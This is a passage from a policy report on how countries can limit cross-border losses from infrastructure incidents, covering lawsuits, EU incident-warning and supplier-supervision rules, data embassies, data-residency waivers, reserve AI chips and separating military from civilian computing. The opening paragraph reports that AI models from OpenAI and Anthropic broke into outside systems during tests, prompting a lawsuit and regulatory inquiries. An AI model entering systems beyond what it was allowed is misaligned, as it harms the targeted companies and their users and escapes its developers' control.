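California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems during tests. Before the lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to CBS News. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models. It plans to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December.

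The Commission has had enforcement powers over such companies only since 2 August. It can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act doesn't cover these tests, because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model on sale in Europe but not the experiment in which the same model broke into a company that Europeans use.

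The overlap can help people abroad. If the research exemption blocks the Commission, the California case can continue, and the facts it brings out may help foreign victims with their own claims. But OpenAI could face conflicting demands, and because fines go to governments, a developer in Kenya who lost work because of the break-in would still have to bring a separate case.

None of these authorities had to prove that a foreign government was involved. If a foreign government's hackers had done the same thing, California would have had little hope of collecting money by suing them.

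### Warnings and supervision across borders

Since the courts offer people abroad so little, governments have more to gain from measures that limit the loss. Faster warnings are among the cheapest. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires cloud providers, data centres and other important companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report usually a month later. In the early warning, the company must mention any likely effect on other countries. If the incident involves at least two member states, the authorities inform the other states involved without delay.

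Warnings mainly reduce losses from interrupted services and stolen data by giving users abroad more time to switch suppliers or cancel their keys. An official warning might have helped the Salesloft customers who wrongly thought they were safe. It would not have helped on the first day, because the company didn't yet know the full extent of the theft.

The European Commission estimated in 2020 that companies new to the rules would have to spend up to 22% more on computer security in the first few years to meet all the directive's duties, including reporting. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully put the directive into national law. The duty to inform others applies only within the EU, so a bank in Kazakhstan or Britain might have to learn of the incident from the news.

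The EU also supervises the technology suppliers that its banks and insurers depend on most. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and fine them for refusing to cooperate. The first list of suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Equinix and Interxion, which rent out data centre space. Supervisors might therefore notice when two cloud services rent space from the same company, which is the kind of dependence that caught CME unprepared.

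This measure mainly protects financial markets and payment services, though a hospital that uses the same cloud as a bank may benefit incidentally. The suppliers pay for the supervision and probably pass some of the cost on to banks. No attack like the strikes on Yandex has tested the measure yet, and the first list included no company whose main business is developing AI models.

### Data embassies and emergency waivers

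Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up the first data embassy, ten years after a wave of cyberattacks on Estonia's government and banks. Estonia keeps copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. The data stays under Estonian law, and Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter Estonia's part of the data centre, much as they would to enter an ordinary embassy. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

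Data embassies mainly prevent permanent data loss. They can also keep services running, but only if the country stores working software there and practises using it. The country has to pay for a second set of machines and secure connections, and the extra copy of its data could be stolen. A data embassy also depends on the host country's safety. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers keep data in its data centres under their home country's law, but such a law could not have protected files from the fire and water damage of March 2026.

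No state seems to have run its government from a formal data embassy during a war, but Ukraine has tried something similar. The Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, while Russia's own policies and Western sanctions concentrated Russian work at home. The lab concludes that Russia is now more exposed than Ukraine.

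#### Permission to leave

Ukraine could move so much data because it relaxed its data residency rules in time. Parliament changed the law about a week before the full-scale invasion, and in early March 2022 the central bank let banks use foreign clouds. Amazon says PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, then moved 270 applications and four petabytes of customer data in under 45 days.

Other countries could agree on such waivers in advance. For instance, a regulator in the Emirates might publish a rule letting banks copy encrypted data to five named countries for 90 days if a second availability zone fails. The banks could test the connection beforehand, and the host countries could promise not to search the data. This would reduce data loss and service interruptions, including for the banks' customers abroad.

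The waiver costs almost nothing, but foreign courts and spies may gain access to the data, and it is hard to be certain that a temporary copy has been returned. Ukraine shows that a national waiver can work, but jointly agreed waivers that take effect automatically still seem to be only an idea.

### Reserve computing power

Members of the International Energy Agency have to store oil equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. Computing power can't be stored in the same way, so a reserve has to consist of machines that are idle or doing work that can stop at short notice.

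Suppose a country needs 1,000 AI chips to keep its hospitals' models running in an emergency. If each chip and its share of the building cost $50,000 and last five years, an idle reserve costs $10 million a year before electricity. It would be cheaper to let university researchers use the chips on condition that they give them up when the hospitals need them. The main drawback would be delays to their research.

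A shared reserve of chips works only if the countries don't all need it at once. If ten countries each need 1,000 chips and depend on different sites, they might manage with 2,000 between them, because more than two sites are unlikely to fail together. If all ten depend on the same site, they need 10,000. Countries that suffer the same spillover are therefore poor partners. A better partner would be a country that relies on a different AI company, if its spare chips can run the affected country's model and the model's developer allows it.

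A reserve of AI chips mainly reduces losses from interrupted AI services. It could also help a little when a chip plant closes, because a country could use the idle chips while it waits for new ones. Cloud companies already keep commercial reserves, but no group of governments appears to have set up a joint one for emergencies.

### Where to build and whom to depend on

Governments can also reduce the danger by keeping military computing separate from civilian computing. The law of armed conflict already requires states to take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from attacks. Just Security's *Data Centers at War* (2026) stresses that peacetime choices about where to put data centers and how to protect them affect the risk to civilians later.

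Just Security describes several options. An army can use its own data centres, as South Korea does, so that attacks on them don't disrupt civilian services. It can rent separate machines, such as the self-contained units that Amazon sells to the Pentagon. If neither is possible, it can at least avoid sites that serve hospitals or banks.

Separating military from civilian computing mainly reduces interruptions to civilian services, at home and abroad, and also takes away an attacker's best legal argument. But armies lose some of the savings and advanced chips that shared commercial clouds provide. Israel says it could not get the same computing power from state-owned sites alone. Attackers may also refuse to believe that a site is purely civilian. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, thinks data centres should never be lawful targets, but it also wants governments, operators and tenants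 to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming targets.

The Red Cross is developing a digital marker to identify the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations, which could make the separation easier to see. Developers announced a prototype in July 2026. The marker could warn off hackers who intend to obey the law, but it would do little to protect a building where a hospital's machines stand beside an army's.

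*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that if an army runs part of its cloud in neutral countries, its enemy may feel compelled to strike there. A country that agrees to host another's data therefore has good reason to exclude military work from the agreement.

Countries that use foreign services can act without waiting for the services' owner. Digital Economic Security Lab found organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova that use Yandex for email or for translating web addresses into machine locations. Since 2022, such use appears to have fallen in every country the lab tracked except Russia. Organisations that had already stopped using Yandex had much less to lose in October. Kazakhstan's government could also require Yandex to run its taxi software locally as a condition of doing business there, though the company might then raise its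 fares or leave.

Building chip plants in more countries is also the main long-term answer to the loss of one, since warnings, waivers and data embassies can't replace lost production. Governments in the United States, Europe and Japan have offered billions in subsidies for new domestic plants, and some of these are already operating. But this approach is slow and expensive, and a new plant in Arizona helps a buyer in India only if it has chips to spare and the American government allows their export.
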